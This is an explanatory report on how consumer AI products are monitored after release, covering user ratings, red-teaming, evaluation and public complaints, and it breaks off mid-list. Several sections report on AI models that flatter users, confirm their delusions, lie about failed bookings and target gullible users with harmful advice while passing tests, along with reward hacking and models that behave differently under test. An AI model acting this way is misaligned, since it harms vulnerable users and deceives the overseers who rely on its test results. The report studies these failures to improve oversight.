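# How consumer AI products are overseen after release: user feedback, red-teaming, evaluation and incident reporting

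## What there is to oversee once an AI product is released

Consumer AI products are programs that the public uses directly and that use an AI model to produce answers, pictures or speech. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are the best known. Others include image generators, talking toys, and companion apps, which play the part of a friend or partner. Post-deployment oversight means finding, judging and correcting faults in a product once the public is using it. The company that makes the product is best placed to do this because it holds the records and can change the code, but users, researchers and public authorities also take part.

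### The parts of a product

The model, which is the part that is named and announced at launch, is a very large statistical program, trained on text, images or sound, that computes a response to its input. The company adds other parts around it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company puts before the user's own words, usually out of the user's sight. Safety filters are separate checks on the model's inputs and outputs, and they can block a message or pass it to a different model. Memory stores facts and earlier chats and adds them to later conversations. The serving hardware is the chips and servers that run the model, together with the software that sends each request to one of them. The interface is everything the user sees and touches, including the default settings.

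Companies change all of these parts without changing the name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant on January 22, 2026, which made the model's default tone more conversational. On January 10, the company had reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question before answering. By mistake, it also reduced the time for the "Extended" setting, which people choose when depth matters more to them than speed, and they got less thinking time than they had chosen until February 4. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending chats from people who show signs of acute distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead of slower reasoning models.

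The same model name can also refer to different models for different users. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats, its Work and Codex tools kept the older version under the same name. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT as GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and as GPT-6 Luna for the Free and Go plans. Two people comparing notes on "GPT-6" may therefore be describing different systems. Memory adds to these differences. heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses* explains that ChatGPT users can see some of the earlier material behind an answer, but that this material stays hidden when they share the chat. Anyone who tries to reproduce a bad answer from a shared chat may then lack part of the input that produced it.

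A fault can appear even when the model and its instructions have not changed. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, mistakenly began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some users met the fault repeatedly while others never saw it.

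### Why tests before release fall short

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word and draws one at random from the likelier candidates, so the same question can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. A test is therefore a sample, and small samples miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 10,000, a thousand test conversations will miss it about nine times in ten (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.90), and testers would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The public would run into it much sooner. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in April 2025; at one conversation each, the fault would turn up about 50,000 times in a week.

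That arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes that testers' conversations resemble real ones. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, point out that most pre-release testing takes place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. One practitioner they consulted stressed that it matters who is using the system, and named children, doctors and people in elder care. A product is also harder to test than a model alone. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes released systems as several models inside larger pipelines, built by companies with strong reasons to release quickly. Some models can also apparently tell a test from ordinary use, which Rao and colleagues cite as a reason to suspect that good behavior in testing may not carry over.

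Some harms also develop over time. Someone who talks to a companion app every night for two months may come to depend on it, even if a tester would find nothing wrong with any single reply. Detecting this kind of harm requires following the same users for weeks, and practitioners in the study by Rao and colleagues listed the cost of such long-term tracking among their difficulties. A product may also respond differently on a tester's new account than on an old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in some cases memory worsened sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. The company had no evidence that memory does so in general.

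### Releasing a change in stages

Because of these limits, companies often try a change on some users before releasing it to everyone. In an A/B test, the company gives two versions of the product to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because the groups then differ, apart from chance, only in the version they received. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. An A/B test can reveal only what its measures pick up, so a version that people enjoy may well win even if it serves them badly.

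A gradual rollout starts with a small share of users and widens as long as nothing goes wrong. Anthropic calls the first recipients "canary" groups. Companies also stagger releases by subscription plan and region. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI offered its "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, to some subscribers first and left out Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

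Rollback means restoring an earlier version. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Removing a whole model from a service as large as ChatGPT takes time. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for flattering users, the rollback took about 24 hours. Companies can change a system prompt more quickly as a stopgap.

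Staged releases make evidence of problems harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming tool in the spring of 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour at any point. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies. Because each change affected different users on a different schedule, the combined complaints looked like a vague general decline. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were not affected.

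### Four ways of finding faults

Who looks for faults in a product matters as much as how they look. The first party is the company that makes the product. A second party is an organisation that uses it, such as a school that gives its pupils a chatbot. A third party is an outsider independent of both.

User feedback comes in two forms. Product feedback consists of the ratings, comments and reports that users send to the company through the product, so the first party collects it and decides who else may see it. A second party can also gather complaints from its own users. Community feedback is what users say about a product in public, on forums, social media and review pages. Nobody runs it, and no procedure obliges anyone to act on it.

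In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a product behave harmfully. They might pose as a thirteen-year-old or hide a dangerous request in a bedtime story. A successful attempt shows that a fault is possible, but not how often ordinary users encounter it. OpenAI uses both its own staff and outsiders to red-team its most advanced models and risky new features. Second and third parties can also red-team a released product, usually with less access.

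To evaluate a product, testers run it through a defined set of tasks or conversations and score the results by a fixed rule. Anyone who repeats the test after an update can compare the scores. Companies evaluate before release and can continue afterwards, and outsiders can evaluate with whatever records they can get. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (steps in which the model operates another program). She found that Claude had moved from reading code first towards editing it first. The symptoms she reported closely matched the faults that Anthropic later acknowledged, though the company's account did not support every claim she made.

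An incident is an event in which an AI product caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. An incident report is a record of that event sent to a company, a public database or an authority. All three parties can write one, and in some cases the law requires it. A flaw report describes a reproducible fault, whether or not it has harmed anyone, and goes to those who can fix it.

None of these is formal oversight by itself. Formal oversight requires a named body with a defined procedure, access to evidence and a duty or power to act. A regulator that investigates incident reports can qualify, unlike a forum full of complaints.

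### What practitioners say about monitoring

The study by Rao and colleagues is the broadest recent survey of this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Staff at the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation read 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal specialists and two that brought in about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers then sorted the material into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table illustrate these categories for a consumer chatbot.

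| Category | What monitoring asks | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Help with homework gets worse after an update |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across the infrastructure? | Replies fail at busy hours |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Users take a confident guess for a checked fact |
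| Security | Is it safe against attack and misuse? | Hidden text on a web page takes control of the chatbot |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | The company keeps children's chats longer than the law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Heavy users withdraw from their friends |

Rao and colleagues' main finding is that the field lacks settled methods. They call best practices, validated methodologies and even common terminology "nascent", and workshop participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor and how. The longest list of difficulties concerned human factors, such as poor knowledge of who the users are and what they want. These difficulties made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Weakness in this area is awkward for companion apps and toys. The workshop evidence consists of notes on participants'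 opinions, and the study does not measure how well any company's monitoring works. It supports the claim that practitioners have no agreed methods, but provides little evidence of how many faults they miss as a result.

### Five tasks

The NIST categories sort monitoring by subject. To compare feedback, red-teaming, evaluation and incident reporting, we need to look instead at how far each one helps in noticing a fault, confirming it, estimating its prevalence (the share of all conversations or users in which it occurs), tracing its cause and getting it corrected.

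A hypothetical meal-planning chatbot stores its users' allergies so that they only have to mention them once. One Monday the company starts shortening the stored notes to save money, and an allergy sometimes drops out of long histories. On Thursday a mother posts online that the chatbot suggested peanut noodles for her allergic son. The company doesn't notice the fault until someone there reads the post and takes it seriously. In August 2025, Anthropic received complaints about real faults early in the month but only opened an investigation towards the end of it, because the first complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones.

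To confirm the fault, an engineer sends the mother's request 50 times from a copy of her account, because replies vary at random and one harmless answer would prove little. Nine of the replies include peanuts. She would have found none if she had used a new account with an empty memory, and might have closed the complaint. Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2026, when two unrelated experiments hid from the company's staff the bug in how earlier reasoning was deleted. The company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

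By now 14 people have complained. That count is almost no help in estimating how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many others got a dangerous recipe and didn't report it or didn't notice. The company draws a random sample of 20,000 conversations with users who once entered an allergy and finds a forbidden ingredient in 60 of them, or 0.3%, give or take about 0.08 percentage points. An outsider could not have made that estimate without the logs.

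The engineer can trace the cause by changing one part at a time. The peanuts disappear when she restores the full notes and leaves the model alone, but remain when she brings back last month's model and leaves the notes short, so the fault lies in the memory. Anthropic found its harmful system-prompt line in much the same way, by removing lines and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Finding the cause is seldom this easy in real products. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writings, lists isolating the root cause across a system's components as one of the two difficulties that sources report most often, alongside gaps in skills and organisation.

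On Friday the company rolls the change back. New notes are safe, but the rollback does not restore the allergies the program already cut from old notes, so the company has to ask those users for them again. It then has to repeat the 50 requests and the sample to check that the fault is gone. The mother could not have done any of this herself, and the company was not obliged to read her post.

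## Ratings and reports sent through the product

The mother in the meal-planning example posted her complaint online, where the company might never have seen it. If she had pressed the thumbs-down button under the peanut recipe, the company would have received the complaint directly, probably with the conversation attached, and an engineer could have started by examining the failed answer. But a popular chatbot receives far more ratings than the company's staff can read, and most are only counted in a total.

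### Where a rating goes

Users first rate an answer with a yes-or-no vote. Many products then open a short form with a list of possible reasons and a box for comments. The product sends the rating and any details to the company with some record of the conversation. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, found that most of the products they examined do not explain whether the company receives the last question or the whole chat, who will see it, or what happens to it.

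The quickest way to use ratings is to count them. Staff can sort the votes by day, product version or the reason users chose, and watch a dashboard for sudden jumps. A jump means something has changed, though it might only be that a designer moved the rating button to a more visible place. The counts also help staff choose between versions in A/B tests.

Reviewers learn much more from reading the conversation behind a rating than from the rating alone, but each conversation takes minutes to read, so they can only look at a sample. The reason the user picked for the rating helps to send the case to the right team.

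Ratings can also become training data. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. To include ratings, a company can train a second model to predict how users will react to an answer and add that prediction to the score. A user's thumbs-up can then affect the answers that everyone else gets.

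*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot whose developers trained it to attract more "Love" reactions. They compared two retrained versions with the original in a live A/B test of at least a million prompts per version. Giving moderate weight to predicted Love reactions in training increased actual ones by 9.7%, and giving them heavy weight increased actual ones by 28%. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to respond warmly to a goodbye. Engineers use the term "reward hacking" when a model raises its score in a way its designers did not want.

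### Why serious complaints miss the thumbs

The study by Frik and colleagues is the most detailed look at the first step on this path, when a user decides whether to press the button. Researchers in Berkeley carried it out with the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no feedback mechanism. The other 32 included ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and six of eBay's own features. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and legal staff, each assessed three products on 11 points, such as how easy the feedback button was to find. Finally, the researchers built a prototype feedback form and tested it in one-hour video sessions with 13 eBay users, who each imagined that an AI feature had gone wrong and showed how they would tell the company.

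Participants readily chose the thumbs when the imagined answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. Some of those with a more serious problem, such as harmful content, passed over the thumbs at first. They searched the menus for a way to report the problem or a link to customer support, and some expected to raise it with the chatbot directly. People did this especially when they thought the thumbs were just a vote and didn't realise that clicking one would open a form. Some participants with technical faults also passed over the thumbs at first.

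In many real products, participants would have struggled to find a suitable option. The lists of reasons always covered topics such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content, and some products placed these below the top level of the menu. Reporting a legal problem usually took more steps than reporting a bad answer. Some products accepted feedback on the web but not on a phone. Users could also misunderstand a suitable option. Participants who saw "Unsafe" thought mainly of physical danger and not of harassment. Many products let users rate a single answer, but few let them comment on an entire chat, which someone who has slowly come to depend on a companion app may need to do because no single answer shows the problem.

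Thirteen participants are too few to show how often users give up on a serious report. All were eBay customers in the United States, aged 36 to 70, and they acted out shopping problems they had not actually had. The expert assessors worked for eBay, as did two of the four researchers. Still, the sessions show a plausible way for the worst complaints to be lost, and anyone can check the gaps in the forms. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs, which participants mostly preferred to stars, flags and text links, and adding a separate "Report a problem" option with a route to customer support.

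### Two equally common faults

Even when everyone finds the button, people use it more for some faults than for others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million conversations in a week and an update introduces two faults that each affect 10,000 of them. The first cuts tables off halfway. The second makes the chatbot agree with people who wrongly suspect a colleague of plotting against them.

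When the chatbot gives users only half a table, 5% of them press thumbs-down because of it, since the nuisance is obvious. Only 0.1% of users whose suspicions the chatbot confirms rate the answer down for agreeing, because they mostly feel understood. Users also press thumbs-down about 5,000 times a week for ordinary reasons such as slow replies and refusals.

| | Cut-off tables | Confirmed suspicions |
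|---|---|---|
| Conversations affected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share rated down because of the fault | 5% | 0.1% |
| Extra thumbs-down in the week | 500 | 10 |
| Change from the usual 5,000 | +10% | +0.2% |

A weekly count of about 5,000 typically varies by chance by about 70 in either direction (roughly its square root). The 500 complaints about tables are far more than that, but the ten about suspicions are too few to detect in the total. The second fault would have to affect half of all conversations to produce 500 complaints. An analyst who used complaints to measure prevalence would conclude that the first fault was 50 times as common as the second.

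Reading the complaints helps only a little. In a random sample of 500 rated-down conversations, a reviewer would expect about 45 cut-off tables and one confirmed suspicion, which she might well dismiss as an oddity. In a random sample of 20,000 from the whole million conversations, rated or not, she would expect about 200 of each.

The example assumes that the second fault attracts at least a few complaints and no extra praise. If people who hear that their suspicions are right press thumbs-up more often than usual, the update will look like an improvement.

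### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. In the spring of 2025, the company released another update, which added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data.

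The resulting model flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its early assessment, the company said the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not quantify how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with the other changes.

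Before release, the new version went through OpenAI's usual checks. The evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, an exercise it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and the company had no pre-launch evaluation that measured it.

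The update had good scores, but a few experts had an uneasy feeling about it, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Over the next two days OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, while complaints spread in public. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday, April 28, they began restoring the earlier version.

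*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March, before the update. The senders described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had. Messages like these would have counted as praise on a rating form. Khaleej Times' reprint under the same title cites four employees who said that the version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

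The accounts differ on what the testers noticed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In either account, OpenAI gave the A/B result more weight than the testers' judgement.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard here because it measured user approval, and the new reward signal had already pushed the model towards answers that users approve of. A check can catch this sort of error only if it uses a different standard, as the testers did when they compared the model with their own idea of good behaviour.

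OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as unreliability or a poor personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its pre-release checks, improve its A/B tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first statement, a few days earlier, it had said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither statement set up an outside check on whether OpenAI keeps these commitments.

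### When users approve of harmful answers

The GPT-4o case is a single update in which several things changed at once. Much more evidence comes from Anthropic, which has studied how people rate conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values.

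The study began with 1.5 million consumer conversations from a single week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's. The most common severe grade was for potential for false beliefs, given to 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. In typical cases, a user described being followed or watched, the chatbot replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user built further on the theory.

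Sharma and colleagues also examined a second dataset of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of positive ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subject areas, so it was not just a result of people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

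The researchers also looked for conversations where the harm seemed to have already happened. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief because of the chatbot still rated the conversation above average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on its advice against their own values, for example by sending a former partner a message it had written. These users often expressed regret in the same conversation, with phrases such as "I regretted it instantly". It seems that ratings can reflect harm that users recognise before they rate, but users who still hold a false belief have no reason to complain.

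The data show that approval and risk are correlated among people who rate Claude, but not that the risky answers caused the approval. Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. People also choose whether to rate, and those who enjoy being told they are right may give higher ratings in general.

Randomised experiments can answer that question. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three of them for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, with 2,405 participants in the United States, and published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behaviour. Forum users had judged the person whose place the participant took to be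 in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum.

In the third experiment, 800 people were randomly assigned to one of two chatbots and discussed a real conflict from their past with it for eight rounds. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, one was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

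People whose chatbot took their side were more convinced they were right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the two imagined-dispute experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10%, 21% and 28% respectively. Yet they rated the quality of the answers 9% to 15% higher across the three experiments, a difference of roughly half a point on a seven-point scale in the live chats. In the live chats and the first imagined-dispute experiment, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions.

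Because participants were randomly assigned to approving or disapproving answers, the approving tone must have caused the better ratings. The size of the effect is less certain because Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, and some of the difference may be dislike of a chatbot that finds fault with everything. The effect on judgement is also harder to call a harm in the live chats than in the imagined disputes, since nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts and some of them may have been right. Participants were asked about their intentions right after one session, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or returned to the chatbot.

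Together, the two studies provide strong evidence that users tend to reward agreement even when it misleads them. Anthropic's data come from real use but cannot establish the cause, while the experiments establish a cause under artificial conditions.

### Training on approval

Researchers had warned about this before the GPT-4o update. In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. These users asked for help with things like personal problems or booking a trip. The researchers retrained the model on new ratings after each round, and within a few rounds it had learned to encourage drug use when users wanted to hear that, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

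The most troubling result came from a version of the experiment in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background text for these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice almost only to them. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training. An average rating would also have hidden the problem, because the other 98% of users got sensible answers.

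The researchers also tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to stop the harmful advice, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, although it made the model look better on the tests. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

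The experiments used only simulated users, who rewarded bad answers according to rules the researchers wrote. The researchers acknowledge that one of their four settings, in which users weigh up a harmful action and then enjoy it, was unrealistic. The models were also small by the standards of 2024 and are far behind current ones. The experiments therefore don't establish how often training on ratings goes wrong in practice, but they do show that it can go wrong for a small minority of users without affecting the averages that a company normally watches. Later evidence from Claude users suggests that the central assumption, that some people reward answers that harm them, is reasonable.

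How much of this reaches a finished product depends on what else goes into the training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Anthropic had built this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. These were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so the model neither favoured such answers, as users did, nor penalised them.

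### What ratings do well

For many everyday faults, such as a misread recipe or a table that is cut off, a thumbs-down does indicate a bad response, and the person who asked is often the best judge. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because something has usually gone wrong when a user presses the button.

Users also provide ratings for free, in far more languages and situations than a company could afford to pay testers to cover. Ratings arrive within minutes of a release, whereas an audit can take weeks. The company can also trace a rating directly to the conversation that prompted it, unlike a complaint without context.

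Ratings can reveal trends that deserve investigation, even if they cannot explain them. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues could look back over a year. Potentially disempowering conversations had become more common among the rated ones, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not say why. The models had changed, but the people who send ratings may have changed too, or may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

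The research also suggests that reviewers should read a sample of thumbs-up conversations, because a company that reviews only thumbs-down ones will miss many in which a chatbot has confirmed a delusion. It would also make sense to ask some users a week later whether the advice had turned out well, because people who regretted a message they had sent rated the conversation much lower. Both steps would cost little compared with training a model.

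However, only the company can take these steps. Sharma and McCain could study half a million rated interactions because they worked at Anthropic at the time. Outside researchers such as Cheng and colleagues had to recruit participants and build their own chatbots. Users who press thumbs-down usually cannot find out whether anyone read their complaint or whether others have made the same one.

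## What users report in public

Users who cannot find the right form inside a chatbot can still post their complaint on a forum, where others can try the same thing. Researchers can study these posts without asking the company. A single post proves little, since the writer may have misread the answer or left out part of the conversation. It starts to count as evidence when other people repeat the test, or when similar posts accumulate and someone measures the change.

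### From one post to a tested claim

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named the process in which ordinary users notice a system's harmful behaviour while using it and start to investigate. They gathered 15 cases and described four stages: a user comes across the problem, the user tells others, people propose and test explanations, and the company or an authority sometimes acts. Many cases stop early or skip a stage.

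Their fullest example concerns Twitter, which used a neural network to choose which part of a photo appeared in a preview. In September 2020, a PhD student named Colin Madland was posting about Zoom's failure to recognise a Black colleague's face on a video call. He tweeted a screenshot of the two of them, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. When he swapped the positions of the two faces, the preview still showed only him.

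Other users then devised better tests. One put Senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a long picture and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. To check whether McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one explained the result, the tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Other people varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs.

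Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) report in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* that activity peaked three days after the first tweet. The press covered the story, and on October 1 Twitter explained how the network worked and acknowledged that it could cause harm. The company removed the network in May 2021. Twitter had said that it tested the system for bias before using it, but users tried pictures its staff had not anticipated. Hand-picked pictures cannot establish how large a bias is, but the users' tests inspired a later formal study by Yee and colleagues that measured it.

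Chatbots are harder to test in this way. Anyone could upload the McConnell picture and look at the preview, but a chatbot's replies vary randomly and it keeps a separate memory for each user, so 50 people who send it the same question have not necessarily run the same test.

Users know things that experts don't, so they can find faults that experts miss. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". In 2022, DeVos and colleagues studied individual users through think-aloud interviews, diaries and workshops. According to Li and colleagues' summary of that work, people's own experience of social bias strongly guided where they looked for faults and what they tried.

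How much proof a complaint needs depends on the claim. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", one screenshot was enough, because the app should never do that. But supporting a claim that a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men requires sending many matched questions and comparing the answers, which few forum users will do.

### Attention and proof

Public complaints have led to very different results. The table combines cases from the two studies.

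| Complaint | Public attention | What people established | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter crops out darker faces (2020) | Very high | Users repeated the effect, and a formal study measured it | Twitter removed the algorithm |
| Twitter crops out women's heads (2019) | Low | Users did almost no testing | Little impact |
| Yelp hides good reviews of businesses that don't buy advertising | High, with almost 700 lawsuits | Nobody proved it | The lawsuits failed |
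| Booking.com inflates the lowest hotel scores | Low | Guests who chose the worst marks still got 2.5 out of 10 | Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1 |
| Apple Card gives women lower credit limits | High | A New York regulator found no unlawful discrimination | The regulator blamed a poorly managed launch |
| Portrait AI, an app that turns photos into paintings, makes people of colour look white | Low | The app's description admits to training mostly on European portraits | An apology, but no fix by the time of the study |

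The two Twitter complaints concerned the same algorithm and came from people with similar-sized followings, but the one about women, made 20 months earlier, got almost no attention. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias by 2020, and that the McConnell test was easy to copy and vary, but leave the question open. The contrast is sharper between Yelp and Booking.com, because the unproven claim about Yelp became famous while the proven one about Booking.com did not. Researchers picked these cases partly because they were well known or well documented, so the table can't be used to estimate how often public complaints are right.

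Li and colleagues studied how the public responds in such cases. They collected 17,984 tweets about four of them (the racial cropping complaint, Apple Card, Portrait AI and an art project that exposed offensive image labels), sorted 1,800 by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. Some tweets proposed explanations or supplied evidence. Others spread the news, put it in a wider context or expressed outrage. The vast majority of participants tweeted once. In three of the four cases, a large burst of activity was followed by a long period with few tweets. Li and colleagues concluded that spreading the news and expressing outrage seemed especially important for getting a response from companies and authorities.

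Public attention on social media is a poor guide to how serious a fault is. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that social media brings out the kinds of problem that can go viral. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was well suited to spreading this way because it seemed to affect everyone and users could easily produce a funny or alarming screenshot. A memory fault that drops one child's allergy from a meal planner is less likely to spread because it affects few people and makes a dull screenshot.

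### Three years of r/ChatGPT

Thousands of posts may show a slow trend even if none of them goes viral. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) looked for such trends in a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT's launch. They analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users, from December 2022 to November 2025. They left out deleted posts and any with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

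The researchers did not choose topics in advance because they wanted to find effects nobody had thought to look for. One program turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Another, a sparse autoencoder, learned 128 features and approximately rebuilt each post's numbers from only four of them. This restriction encourages each feature to capture a recognisable theme. Posts with more votes and comments had more influence on the learning. A language model then gave each feature a short description, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy".

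The researchers set aside 42 features that were generic, very rare, or about images and product releases. For the other 86, the language model decided three times whether each post matched, and the majority answer counted. This gave the share of each day's posts on a theme, which the researchers smoothed over 30 days. They described each theme's history with a line that can bend only on certain dates:

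λ(t) = β0 + Σ γj max(0, t − τj)

Here λ(t) is the estimated share of posts on day t, and β0 is the starting share. Each τj is the date of one of 12 major OpenAI releases. The term max(0, t − τj) is zero until that release and then equals the number of days since. γj is the change in the line's slope at the release, and Σ adds up the effects of all the releases. Suppose a theme starts at 0.7% of posts and its line bends at only one release, where γ is 0.004 percentage points a day. The line reaches 1.7% 250 days after that release. A second release with a γ of −0.004 would make it level again.

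A line with up to 12 bends can follow almost any wiggle in the data, so the fitting program added a bend only if it improved the fit enough. The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept the bends that appeared in at least half of them.

The trends in posts about therapy and attachment to ChatGPT both turned upward on May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the change lasted. Therapy posts rose from 0.7% of the forum in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Attachment posts rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Mostly different people wrote the two kinds of post: 2,253 posts were about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, but only 364 were about both. People writing about attachment also complained of a recent drop in quality much more often (in 6.6% of posts, against 1.0% for therapy), which suggests that updates affect them more.

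The line could bend only in January, May or July 2024, so the result shows only that May fitted best of the three. ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI began rolling out in April 2024, could also have contributed to the rise, and Dai and colleagues do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused it.

### An alarm in October 2024

Looking back from 2026, the researchers knew which themes had mattered. To test whether someone could have spotted the rise at the time, they built a monitoring method called PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) and ran it on the old posts in chronological order.

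1. The program learns an initial set of features, 64 in this trial, from the first 16 weeks of posts.
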